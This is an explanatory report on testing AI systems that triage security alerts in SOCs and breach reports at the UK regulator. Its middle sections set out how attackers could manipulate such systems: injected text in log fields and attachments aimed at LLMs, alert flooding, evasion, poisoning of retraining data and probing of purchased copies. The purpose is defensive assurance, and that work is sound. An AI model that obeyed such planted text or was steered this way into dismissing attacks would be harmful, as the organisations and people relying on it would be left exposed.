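# Assuring AI That Allocates Responses to Cyber Breaches

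## What these systems decide and how they work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates signs of attack. Its detection tools raise far more warnings than its analysts can investigate, and most are harmless. Regulators that receive reports of data breaches face a slower version of the same problem. Both must divide limited investigative effort among many cases, and both can delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) some of the decisions about which cases to close, which to take first, whom to assign and what to do immediately. "Allocation" here means dividing that effort, not assigning legal liability for a breach.

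A wrong decision can stay hidden for a long time because people may never review a case after the system closes it. Testing such a system has to begin with what it decides and what information it has to base those decisions on.

### From a web request to a contained server

Suppose someone asks a company's web server for an old backup folder that does not exist. The server refuses and writes one line in its log, recording the time, the address the request came from, the path, an error code in the 400s, and the name the visitor's software gave for itself (the "user agent"). One such line means little, since people often follow dead links. Several hundred in a minute, each for a different folder, usually mean that a program is guessing folder names to find something to attack. Security people call this directory enumeration.

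The log line goes to the SIEM (security information and event management system), where the SOC collects and searches its logs and alerts. Detection rules run over whatever arrives there. An alert records only that some activity matched a suspicious pattern. One rule may raise an alert for any error in the 400s, another for repeated errors from one source. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of activity from an enterprise network through a SIEM. In their sample, 220 of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack came from two rules like these.

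A junior analyst now has to decide whether the alert is worth investigating. This step is called triage, and the staffing scheme in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) assigns it to tier 1. The analyst searches the SIEM to find out what else the address asked for, whether any request succeeded, and whether the address belongs to the company's own vulnerability scanner. Each check requires a query in the particular SIEM's language and a comparison across several logs, work that *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) identifies as a main bottleneck. Local knowledge often settles whether an alert matters. A SOC manager told Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, that a language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because a large encrypted transfer at night looks much like data theft.

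Suppose one of the requests reaches an outdated plugin and succeeds, and minutes later the server starts running commands it has never run before. The tier 1 analyst escalates to a tier 2 analyst, who reconstructs what happened and starts containment, meaning any action that limits the breach, such as isolating the server from the network or disabling an account the intruder has used. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and hunt for the same traces on other machines.

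Some of these people may not work for the company. Organisations often outsource monitoring, either for nights and weekends or as a first-line service that escalates to internal staff, according to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, the yearly survey by the security training company SANS (Crowley, 2026). A company may then depend on a triage system that it did not choose and cannot easily inspect.

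### From a breach report to an investigation

Suppose the intruder copied a table of customer records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company to notify the regulator of certain breaches, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. In the United Kingdom the regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose staff work from an internal document, the *Guide to assessing personal data breaches*, last revised in January 2023.

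An officer first assesses each report within seven days. Staff have to spot large or high-profile cases sooner so that they can refer them or warn the right department, and a daily email and a list of "hot topics" help them know what to look for. The officer can close a report (with advice if needed), ask the company for more information, or refer it for investigation. The team aims to close or refer 80% of reports within 30 days.

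Much of this depends on officers' judgement. They weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, what kind of data the company held and why, whether the cause was a systemic failure or one person's mistake, what the company has done for the people affected, and whether it has had similar breaches before. A breach that affects very many people may still lead to no regulatory action, and officers also have to consider whether a few people, or even one, suffered badly.

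The rule for cyber attacks is simpler. The breach team keeps low-level phishing cases in which the organisation had protections in place and contained the damage, and it routinely refers all other attacks to a specialist cyber team. The intrusion through the plugin would go to that team. But the officer has to apply the rule to the company's description of events. For example, under the ICO's guide, officers should refer a case in which an attacker breaks into an account by guessing passwords and then sends scam emails from it, because the break-in came first. If the company reported only the scam emails, the case could look like routine phishing. The officer can mostly only write back and ask, whereas a SOC analyst who doubts an alert can search the logs.

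### Four decisions

Triage in the narrow sense is one of four decisions that an AI system may take or influence in these two stories.

| Decision | What the system produces | In the SOC | At the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close or escalate | A yes or no for each case | Tier 1 closes the alert or passes it to tier 2 | An officer closes the report or refers it |
| Rank | An order among open cases | A server with customer data comes before a test machine | A high-profile breach comes before a routine one |
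| Assign people | Analysts or hours for each case or period | A manager calls in extra staff as alerts pile up | The cyber team takes the intrusion, the breach team the minor phishing |
| Act | A change to a system, or an instruction | An analyst isolates the server | An officer contacts a company that rates the risk to people as high but has not told them |

The first two overlap in practice. If 1,000 alerts arrive in a day and analysts reach the top 700, the system that ranked them has in effect closed the other 300, though no record shows a decision to dismiss them. Two companies that sell AI for SOCs have commissioned surveys that covered uninvestigated alerts. Respondents to Prophet Security's survey left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or resources, IT-Online (2026) reported. Dropzone AI put the share at 55%, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing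 AI in the SOC*. Both firms benefit from a high figure and the two figures are far apart, so neither is a good measurement. It is still plausible that some alerts go unread for lack of staff, and a test that counts only explicit dismissals will miss them.

Ranking also differs from closing because whether a ranked alert gets attention depends on what else is in the queue. A real attack that would have been read yesterday can go unread today, even if the system gives it the same score. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) account for this scarcity by treating triage as a constrained decision, in which a method must find real threats while keeping unnecessary escalations under a fixed limit.

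### Four kinds of system

The oldest and simplest kind is a classifier, which turns each case into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The ICO has run a small one since May 2021, though for a humbler purpose than breach reports. It sorts mail to the inbox where organisations register and pay their data protection fee, about 23,000 emails a month according to the ICO's *Registration Inbox AI* (2022). The method is naive Bayes, which multiplies how common a type of email is by how typical each of its words is of that type:

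P(address change | words) ∝ P(address change) × P(word 1 | address change) × P(word 2 | address change) × …

The program makes the same calculation for the alternative and scales the results so they add up to one. If the email is at least 80% likely to be about a change of address, the sender gets an automatic reply with a link to the right form. Otherwise the sender gets an ordinary acknowledgement.

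A SOC classifier works the same way on different inputs, such as the rule that fired, the machine concerned and the hour. SOCs often lack the good stock of past cases with known answers that the ICO had. Many SOC classifiers therefore learn only what ordinary activity looks like and score each alert by how far it departs from that. Ghifiardi and Rachman compare two of these. An isolation forest repeatedly cuts the data at random and gives a high score to any case that a few cuts separate from the rest. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild harmless alerts, so an alert it rebuilds badly is probably unlike them. These two and a third method, which learned its actions from rewards, put largely different groups of alerts at the top. So the choice of method changes which attacks an analyst sees first, even where the methods look equally good on average.

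A learned staffing policy decides how much analyst time to spend on alerts, and when, and need not judge individual alerts. In queueing theory, when alerts arrive at rate λ and analysts clear them at rate μ, the backlog grows without limit if the ratio λ/μ stays at 1 or above. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a study of one such alert-inspection system, assumes that analysts give 80% of a shift to alerts and that this is just enough on a normal day. When alerts surge, the manager can draw on the remaining 20%, then on some of the managers' own time, then on on-call analysts. A team that clears 1,020 alerts a day at 80% effort can clear 1,275 at full effort, so a day with 1,500 alerts still leaves 225 uncleared. Based on the backlog and the remaining reserve, a learned policy chooses how much of the reserve to use now and how much to hold for tomorrow. Such a policy usually comes from reinforcement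 learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and keeps those that earn the most reward, here for a short backlog at low cost. Because the policy responds to alert volume, anyone who can create alerts can influence it.

The third kind is a large language model (LLM) that summarises or organises text. The ICO uses one to open cases. Officers used to spend 12 to 15 minutes typing the details of each emailed complaint or query into the case system. Now OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extracts the details and the software creates the case, according to the ICO's *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*. The office creates about 6,340 cases a month and expects automation to handle more than 90% of them. Officers check each new case against the original email, and the system does not decide the case's outcome or priority. Like the inbox classifier, it is not a breach-triage system, but it shows how an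 LLM can influence a case without deciding it. If an officer relies on a summary that omits a detail, the officer will decide the case without considering that detail.

The same kind of model can recommend a verdict when given a little more context. In a demonstration in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), software first added the importance of the machine and any known threat reports to each alert. The LLM then closed an alert about an odd user agent from the company's software build system and escalated an attack on an important web server. The demonstration illustrates the task, but it used six invented alerts, far too few to measure performance.

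An LLM agent gathers its own evidence. It receives one alert and a set of search tools, runs a search, reads the result and chooses the next search, until it stops and gives a verdict with reasons. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes such a loop, in which an "investigator" model starts with the alert text and a query that gives an overview of the logs. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested could list related alerts by rule, machine and time, follow an address or user name through the records, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up a machine's identity. For the web request, an agent might list the other errors from the same address, search for that address in the rest of the logs, and then check what the server did in the following hour.

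This means that the agent, unlike a classifier, must choose where to look and when to stop. Mistakes in either choice can go unnoticed. An empty search result may mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong hour. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to dismiss real attacks when their searches returned nothing.

Some designs divide the work among several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent routes the alert to the relevant investigations, others carry these out by querying the SIEM and the records of users and machines, and a last one combines the results. The system escalates if any investigation does, so it misses a real attack only if every investigation misses it. This rule also increases false alarms. If four investigations each wrongly escalate 5% of harmless alerts, independently of one another, the combined system wrongly escalates about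 19% of them.

A single alert may pass through several of these systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, distinguishes four stages after an alert appears: filtering, prioritisation, correlation with other alerts, and help for the analyst. If a crude filter removes an attack at the first stage, even an excellent agent at the last stage cannot help with it, so a tester needs to know everything that can drop a case.

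### How widely SOCs use them

AI is now common in security operations centers (SOCs), but much of its use is informal. Crowley reports that 79% of the 444 respondents to the June 2026 SANS survey use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Most use is by individuals, without governance or consistent checking. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises so do the risks* covers a separate SANS survey, in which active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% to 78% in a year, while the share of practitioners who reported significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%.

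The vendors' figures need more care. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), based on a commissioned survey of 250 professionals, reports that 40% of organisations have deployed AI in the SOC, 56% are evaluating or piloting it and 4% have no plans to use it. In Dropzone AI's own survey, 39% had it in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* reports that 67% of organisations use agentic AI, but its question covered everything an organisation uses for cyber security, not just the SOC. Most likely, somewhat more than a third of SOCs use AI as a regular part of their work. None of these figures shows how many let it close an alert with no person involved.

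Interviews by Thurner and colleagues suggest that this last number is small, or was until recently. They spoke to 25 practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Almost all found LLMs helpful for summarising reports on current threats, and one SOC moved LLM-written incident reports from trial to production during the study. For triage, a majority clearly preferred assistance to automation. The exception was the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees, who had an LLM triaging one alert, the "impossible traveller", which is triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The sample is small and mostly Western European, and everyone in it already had experience with LLMs, so if anything it should lean towards enthusiasm for them.

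Official opinion favours using AI in cyber defence, provided that people check its output against the evidence and approve any action with serious consequences. It does so on the grounds that AI can sort risks better, speed up detection and response, and relieve analysts of repetitive work.

### Evidence from the person under investigation

These systems are unusual to test because those under investigation write part of the evidence. In the web-request case, the attacker chose the path, the user agent and the pace of the requests, and could have put any text into the first two. Once inside the server, an intruder may also be able to delete or forge later log lines. The breach report has a milder version of this problem, because the company that describes the breach is the one whose security the ICO will judge. The company could mislead the system without lying, for example by leaving out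 the password-guessing that came before the phishing. Practitioners know about the problem. Thurner and colleagues deliberately left attacks such as prompt injection (text that a language model mistakes for an instruction) off the list of risks they showed to interviewees, but the interviewees kept bringing them up.

Assurance for such a system means justified confidence in a stated claim. The claim has to come first, and it has to be one that evidence could count against. "The system triages alerts well" is too loose to test. A testable claim is "At this SOC, the system dismisses at most two in every hundred web-server alerts that belong to real attacks, even when the attacker knows how it works." The last clause matters most. A thousand recorded attacks by people who had never heard of the system could support the rest of the claim, but they would not show that the limit holds against an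 attacker who knows how the system works.

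## Stating what must be shown, and against which attacker

A triage system could keep its missed attacks below two in every hundred by escalating everything, but analysts would then have as much to read as before. A claim about such a system therefore needs to limit the workload the system creates as well as the miss rate. It also has to describe the attacker more precisely than as someone who "knows how it works". A usable claim is that, for this decision at this organisation, the miss rate stays below m and the workload below w against an attacker with stated access, knowledge and budget.

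The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the system dismisses. Workload here means the analyst time its escalations take up in a day. Leaving out any part makes the claim too easy to satisfy. If the claim omits the attacker's budget, for instance, a tester who gives up after ten attempts and one who gives up after ten thousand can both report that the system withstood the attack.

### One day's alerts

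Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them come from attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. Its system escalates 95% of the attack alerts and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On an average day it escalates 9.5 attack alerts and 499.5 harmless ones, so under 2% of the 509 escalated alerts come from attacks. It closes the other 9,491, including an average of one attack alert every two days.

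The general formula, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-alarm rate f, is:

share of escalations that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Because harmless alerts outnumber attack alerts by 999 to 1, the share of escalations that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. Catching all ten attack alerts would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%. To make half of all escalations real, the SOC would have to cut f from 5% to about 0.095%, or one harmless alert in every 1,050. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe this as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection in security, which needs very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks. They add that trying to achieve both at once leaves models more open to attack.

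Overall accuracy conceals all of this. The example system decides 95% of alerts correctly. A system that closed every alert unread would score 99.9%.

The figures also depend on whether one counts alerts or whole attacks. An attack may raise one alert or hundreds, and an analyst who investigates any of them may uncover the whole attack. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), a study of how to prioritise alerts when the attacker knows the method, counts an attack as successful only if the defender inspects none of its alerts. If the example system judged each alert independently, an attack that raised three alerts would escape only once in 8,000 times. But independence is unlikely, because alerts from one attack tend to share a source address, a rule and much of their wording. Whatever misled the system about one of them will probably mislead it about the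 rest. Anyone making a claim about the system should count whole attacks where possible, and make it plain when they count alerts instead.

### When an alert is worth an analyst's time

The 5% false-alarm rate comes from a threshold that somebody set. To see where it ought to lie, let p be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack, L the loss that a prompt investigation would avoid if it does, and C the cost of investigating. Closing the alert costs pL on average. Investigating it costs C whether or not there was an attack. So the analyst should investigate when

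pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

Suppose an investigation takes ten minutes and costs £10, and catching an attack early saves £100,000. An alert is then worth investigating if the chance that it is real exceeds a threshold of one in 10,000. An alert that the example system escalates has a 1.9% chance of being real, so investigating it avoids an expected loss of about £1,900, well above the £10 cost. An alert that the system closes has about one chance in 19,000, so investigating it would avoid only about £5. Closing it is right only while the saving from catching an attack early is below about £190,000. On a server whose loss would cost £1 million, the analyst should investigate the alerts that the system would close, so a single threshold for every machine is hard to justify.

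L covers only the loss that is still preventable. If an intruder copied the customer table an hour ago, investigating will not undo that theft, though it may stop the next one. For a regulator, the avoidable loss is largely harm to people who could still be warned, and a sum of money represents that harm badly when a breach hurts a few people severely. The rule also needs p to be a real probability. An isolation forest's score measures how unusual an alert is, so it cannot go into the formula directly.

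The rule doesn't account for how many analysts are available. Before any sorting, the average alert in the example has one chance in 1,000 of being real and is worth £100, so the rule would have analysts investigate all 10,000. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. Tong and colleagues add a limit by giving each type of alert an investigation cost and requiring that the total cost of all investigations not exceed the defender's budget for the period.

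The best way to use a fixed number of hours is to take cases in descending order of avoided loss per hour, pL/h, where h is the time a case needs. This order can be slightly wrong when a single case takes up much of the day. An alert on a customer database might have a 2% chance of being real, with £200,000 at stake, and need four hours of work. Investigating it avoids £4,000 on average, or £1,000 an hour. A laptop alert with a 3% chance of being real, £30,000 at stake and a quarter of an hour's work avoids only £900 on average, but £3,600 an hour. Spending the four hours on sixteen such laptop alerts instead would avoid £14,400 on average.

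The last case that analysts reach sets the threshold under this ranking, and the threshold rises as the queue grows. An attacker can exploit every term in the ranking. They can lower p by appearing harmless, raise h by surrounding the intrusion with irrelevant events, and lower L by entering through a machine that the company rates as unimportant. They can also trigger extra alerts, which raise the threshold for every other case.

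### Why the two errors need separate limits

The two errors are better limited separately than as a combined total, because the SOC learns about them in very different ways. An analyst who receives a wrong escalation finds that it was harmless and closes it, which leaves a record, so the SOC can count its false alarms from ordinary work. A wrong dismissal usually leaves no such record and may be discovered only when the intruder does visible damage or an outsider reports stolen data. If the system is later trained on its own past decisions, the missed attack may even be used as an example of harmless activity.

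A combined figure would mix a number that the SOC can observe with one that it mostly cannot, and an improvement in the first could hide a worsening in the second. The example system makes about 500 errors a day. A rival system that missed all ten attack alerts but raised only 100 false alarms would make 110 errors, and would score better on any measure that counted errors equally. Weighting misses more heavily helps, but the right weight depends on how common attacks are, and attackers can change that from one week to the next.

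The limit on wrong escalations should be stated in analyst hours, not as a false-alarm rate, because analysts have no more time when more alerts arrive. At a steady 5% rate, 10,000 alerts produce 500 false alarms and 40,000 produce 2,000.

### Five routes into the decision

Two public catalogues supply standard names for attacks on AI systems. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *ATLAS* (2020), maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists individual techniques and grades each one "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", in rising order of evidence. Neither catalogue is specific to triage, so some names fit it better than others.

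| Route | What the attacker does | Nearest NIST name | Nearest MITRE technique and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the evidence | Writes into a field that the system reads | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015); evasion (NISTAML.022) | Indirect LLM prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), demonstrated; Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), realized |
| Volume of alerts | Triggers more cases than the system or its analysts can handle | Energy-latency attack (NISTAML.014), a partial match | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), feasible; Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), demonstrated |
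| Choice and timing | Picks a method, machine or hour that the system handles badly | Evasion, a partial match | Evade AI Model, a partial match |
| Training and reference data | Corrupts past cases or the records that the system looks up | Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), realized |
| Observation | Tries something and watches how the defender reacts | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Verify Attack (AML.T0042), demonstrated |

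An attacker can manipulate an LLM through text because the model receives its instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a website runs what a visitor typed as a database command. A classifier has no instructions to override, but an attacker can still alter the words or numbers it scores until the case falls on the harmless side of the threshold, which NIST calls evasion.

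The volume route shows why a tester should not simply copy a catalogue. NIST's availability attacks interfere with other people's access to the AI system, but in a SOC the model may run perfectly while the analysts behind it are overwhelmed. MITRE describes that case, including floods of minor events that force people to review an AI agent's actions, but gives it only the lowest grade. That grade reflects limited evidence about attacks on AI systems, not the attack's difficulty, since anyone who can send a web request can probably raise an alert.

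NIST defines evasion as modifying an input so that the model misjudges it, but an attacker can also exploit the system by choosing which attack to launch and when, without modifying anything. An intruder who learns that analysts rarely reach a certain type of alert can use an attack that raises that type. In Tong and colleagues' model, the attacker looks at the alerts still waiting before choosing an attack, and so can strike when the queue is already long.

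Poisoning takes patience, but attackers have done it. Vassilev and colleagues report campaigns in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. They also describe a case in which someone submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects and classifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify that family. Both systems kept learning from incoming data. A SOC that retrains its triage model on recently closed alerts gives attackers a similar opportunity.

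An intruder seldom sees the system's score but can see whether the defender blocks an address, disables an account or does nothing. MITRE adds that an attacker may test an attack privately on a copy of the model, where the defender has little chance of noticing.

A test plan should identify these attacks by name as well as number, because in June 2025 NIST flagged an error on the page where the report by Vassilev and colleagues begins its index of attack numbers.

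### Who can write each field

A tester can find out which routes are open by taking one record and asking who controls each field. The answers for the web request from the running example are below.

| Field in the web log | Who writes it | What an outside attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Path and any search terms | The visitor | Insert text, or disguise the request |
| User agent | The visitor | Pose as an ordinary browser or a known scanner, or insert text |
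| Referrer (the page the visitor supposedly came from) | The visitor | Invent it, or insert text |
| Source address | The server, from the connection | Send requests from many rented or hijacked machines |
| Time | The server's clock | Choose the hour and the pace |
| Status code | The server | Choose requests that produce the code wanted |
| Size of the reply | The server | Split a large download into small ones |
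| Importance of the machine | The company's own inventory | Pick a machine with a low rating |

A system that bases its verdict mainly on the first three fields is relying on the attacker's own claims. The next four fields record real events, but the attacker chooses which events occur. Only the inventory is beyond an outsider's control, but the attacker can still choose among its entries.

Two details of configuration can change these answers. Many web servers sit behind another machine that forwards requests to them, and some record the visitor's address from a line in the request that the visitor can forge. An intruder who controls the server can rewrite its local log, but not the copies that have already reached the SIEM, unless the intruder also gets into the SIEM. The claim should state whether the attacker is still outside or already has a foothold, because the same field can be good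 evidence in one case and worthless in the other.

In a breach report the company writes nearly everything, and two different parties may want to mislead the regulator.

| Field in the breach report | Who writes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The company | It omits the break-in, or repeats a false trail that the intruder left |
| When the company found out | The company | It gives a later date, to appear within the 72 hours |
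| People and records affected | The company | It guesses low, or the intruder deleted the logs that would show the number |
| Kind of data | The company | It describes sensitive records in general terms |
| Likely consequences | The company | It plays them down |
| Measures taken | The company | It lists plans as if they were finished |
| Attached scam email or ransom note | The intruder, with the company passing it on | It contains text aimed at an LLM that reads the file |
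| Date of receipt | The regulator's system | The company chooses a busy day |
| Earlier breaches | The regulator's own records | A group of companies reports under several names |

Most of the misleading entries in this table require no skill with AI, and a company that has lost its logs may report a low number in good faith. The attachment is the intruder's most direct way into the regulator's system, and it is easy to overlook because the company sends it. A third party could also submit false reports in bulk unless the regulator confirms who sent each one.

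### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to hide an attack, divert investigators, exhaust them, or provoke a harmful response. Each aim threatens a different part of the claim.

Hiding raises the miss rate directly. Diversion also causes misses, but tests on single alerts cannot detect them, because the system may judge both the decoy and the real attack correctly and still send the only free analyst to the decoy. A tester has to run the whole queue to see this. Exhaustion threatens the workload limit and can take more than a day. The techniques that MITRE grades highest include degrading a model's results over time until the organisation loses confidence in it and goes back to doing the work by hand.

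Harmful responses are a danger only where the system can act. An attacker who makes an administrator's account look stolen might get the system to disable it during an incident, locking out the defenders. Neither m nor w covers this, so a system that can contain breaches also needs a limit on wrong actions. NIST's taxonomy also includes theft of private information, which matters for an agent that reads sensitive logs and can send messages outside the organisation. This should have its own test, because a system can allocate every case correctly and still leak data.

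### What the attacker knows and can spend

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the system works but may be able to send inputs and see the results. Grey-box attackers lie in between, and most serious intruders a SOC faces are probably of this kind. They may learn from a technical blog which product a company uses, then buy it themselves. MITRE notes that many systems rely on the same underlying models, so an attacker can look for weaknesses through a public service and try them on a private one.

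Tong and colleagues assume a much better informed attacker, who sees every alert still waiting and knows both which ones the defender has inspected and what the defender's policy is. Only the defender's choice in the current round is hidden, because the policy is partly random and the defender chooses after the attack. They justify this assumption by saying that it spares them from guessing what real attackers know. In their model the defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so an attacker who knew less could not leave the defender worse off.

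That argument is sound for the moves inside the model, which are fewer than they first appear. The attacker picks from a list of attacks, each of which raises various types of alert with known probabilities. The attacker cannot write text that changes how an LLM reads an alert, or corrupt the training data. In the model, an attack also fails if someone investigates its alerts in time, though tired analysts overlook things. An attacker can therefore know everything about a system and still have very little access to it, and a test against that attacker is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a less informed one with more access. Access and knowledge are separate parts of the claim for this reason.

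Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off in which systems built to withstand attack may be less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a SOC that prepares only for intruders with full knowledge of its system could catch fewer of the ordinary ones. It seems best to test against two attackers, one who has the product but not the local settings and one who has both, and to state a limit for each. The gap between the two results also shows how much the defence depends on keeping the local settings secret.

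The attacker's budget is the hardest part to specify. In Tong and colleagues' model, each attack has a cost and the total must stay within the attacker's budget. They suggest estimating the costs from the complexity ratings in CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, but concede that the budget itself is difficult to estimate. Records of past incidents offer limited help. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a study commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found few suitable real cases to review.

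For testing, it is more useful to measure the attacker's resources in counts than in money: how many alerts they can add in a day, how many versions of an attack they can try, and how many accounts or machines they control. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. A program that guesses folder names sends that many requests within a few minutes. This comparison overstates the attacker's ability, since those methods need to see the classifier's answer to each query and a SOC does not publish its verdicts. But an attacker working against a purchased copy of the product may see every answer, and the number of tries is limited mainly by patience.

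Real attackers may not need such methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passed the images it was unsure about to security analysts. Among 4,600 of these images, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to deceive the detector. The alterations were simple, such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none came from mathematical optimisation. A test should therefore begin with simple alterations, and if a system fails on those, a white-box test is unnecessary.

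### Why an average is the wrong summary

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 recorded attacks through the example system. In 900 of them a program guessed folder names, and the system misses 9. In the other 100 an intruder logged in with a stolen password, and the system misses 41. The total is 50 misses, or the familiar 5%. That figure describes future attacks only if the two kinds come in the same proportions. An intruder who knows about the weakness will always use a stolen password and escape 41% of the time. If all ten of a day's attack alerts were of that kind, the same system would miss about four a day instead of one every two days.

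The proportions in a test set are the tester's choice, or an accident of what somebody happened to record. The attacker is free to choose others. For an attacker who can choose, the relevant figure is the highest miss rate among the attacks that their access, knowledge and budget allow:

worst-case miss rate = the maximum of miss(a) over every attack a within the attacker's means

Vassilev and colleagues draw the same distinction between accuracy (average-case performance) and robustness (worst-case performance), and recommend evaluating both together because improving one can worsen the other. The average is still a fair estimate of how the system copes with the many attackers who scan the whole internet without knowing or caring what defends a particular server, provided the mix of cases is realistic. It also suits estimates of the ordinary workload, since nobody selects the harmless alerts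 to cause trouble until an attacker starts flooding the system with them.

The maximum acceptable miss rate should depend on how much harm an attack would do. Tong and colleagues have their attacker weigh the reward from each attack against the chance of detection. An attack that escapes detection 41% of the time and costs the victim £10,000 does £4,100 of damage per attempt on average, while one that escapes 1% of the time but costs £1 million does £10,000. A single limit on the miss rate would direct attention to the first attack, even though the second does more damage on average, so a SOC with a few very valuable systems should set a stricter limit for attacks on those.

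A more serious difficulty is that testers can only take the maximum over attacks they have thought of, and the true worst case may be higher. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers repeatedly publishing defences that had been tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. In one project, researchers got past 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for each one. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want those who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. A claim should record how hard the testers tried to find successful attacks, as well as the highest miss rate they found.

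The maximum can be too high if the test includes attacks that could not happen. Methods for fooling image classifiers can change pixels freely, but an altered web request must remain valid and still exploit the plugin. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods borrowed from images produced network traffic that could not exist. Testers should therefore run each altered attack against a real copy of the target before counting its result. The highest of many rates may also be high by chance if each is based on only a few cases, so every type of attack needs enough cases of its own.

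### The claim written out

For the SOC in the example, a full claim might read as follows. When the system decides whether to close or escalate web-server alerts, it dismisses at most 2% of attacks of each type on an attached list, and its escalations take at most 100 analyst hours a day. Both limits hold against an outsider who can write the path, user agent and referrer, can add 1,000 alerts a day, owns a copy of the product but has not seen this SOC's settings, and can try 500 versions of each attack.

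The example system fails the first limit even when no one is trying to deceive it, because its average miss rate is 5%. It meets the second limit on an ordinary day. Its 509 escalations, at ten minutes each, take about 85 hours, so the 100-hour limit leaves room for 91 more. But the attacker chooses what the 1,000 extra alerts look like, and can push the system past the limit by making about one in eleven convincing enough to be escalated. If the extra alerts were like the usual harmless ones, the system would escalate about 50 of them and stay within the limit.

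## Measuring accuracy on cases with known answers

The first test uses cases whose answers the tester knows and in which nobody tries to deceive the system. Failing it is enough to reject a claim that the system is accurate against an attacker who adapts, but passing it doesn't establish that claim. The tester chooses the cases, decides the right answer for each, hides the answers from the system, and lets it search the logs as it would in real use. The tester then compares the system's errors with those of much simpler methods, counting them separately for each type of attack. Mistakes in these steps usually make a system look better than it is.

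### Choosing cases that need a decision

Several public benchmarks cover SOC work, but some of them don't require a system to close or escalate anything. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) consists of multiple-choice questions about malicious software and published threat reports. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores, neither of which measures how often a model would dismiss an attack. Exact match gives credit only if the model picks all the correct options and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options picked by the number of options that are correct, picked or both. If A and C are correct and the model picks A, B and C, it scores zero on exact match and two-thirds on Jaccard.

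*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an analyst's work. Agents search 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud environment to answer 7,542 questions. The researchers linked related pieces of evidence into a graph, and a language model wrote each question from two points on it, using one as background and the other as the answer. An agent that does well can follow connections between pieces of evidence. But because every question has an answer, the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise when it has looked hard enough and found nothing. An agent in a SOC needs that ability because most alerts there lead to nothing.

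*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) includes harmless cases in its benchmark, SIABench. One part has 135 alerts, of which 55 are real and 80 false. The agent receives each alert with a recording of network traffic and must decide whether the alert is real. A tester can work out a miss rate from this, although someone has already picked out the traffic worth looking at. Another part has 25 incidents for deeper analysis. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25.

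Two other datasets contain real cases. *CORTEX* uses several thousand investigations from working SOCs. Freitas and Gharib (2024) released GUIDE in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*. It contains one million incidents from 6,100 Microsoft customers over two weeks. Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, instead gives the agent a single alert, and the agent has to find everything else by searching a working SIEM.

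| Benchmark | What the system gets | What it must produce | Source of the answers | Gives a miss rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberSOCEval* | A malware or threat report | Choices from a list | Question writers | No |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and searchable logs | A fact | A graph of linked evidence | No |
| SIABench, alert part | An alert and a traffic recording | Real or false | Labelled traffic | Yes |
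| *CORTEX* | An alert record and search tools | Needs action or not, with reasons | Outcomes of past investigations | Yes, if testers report it |
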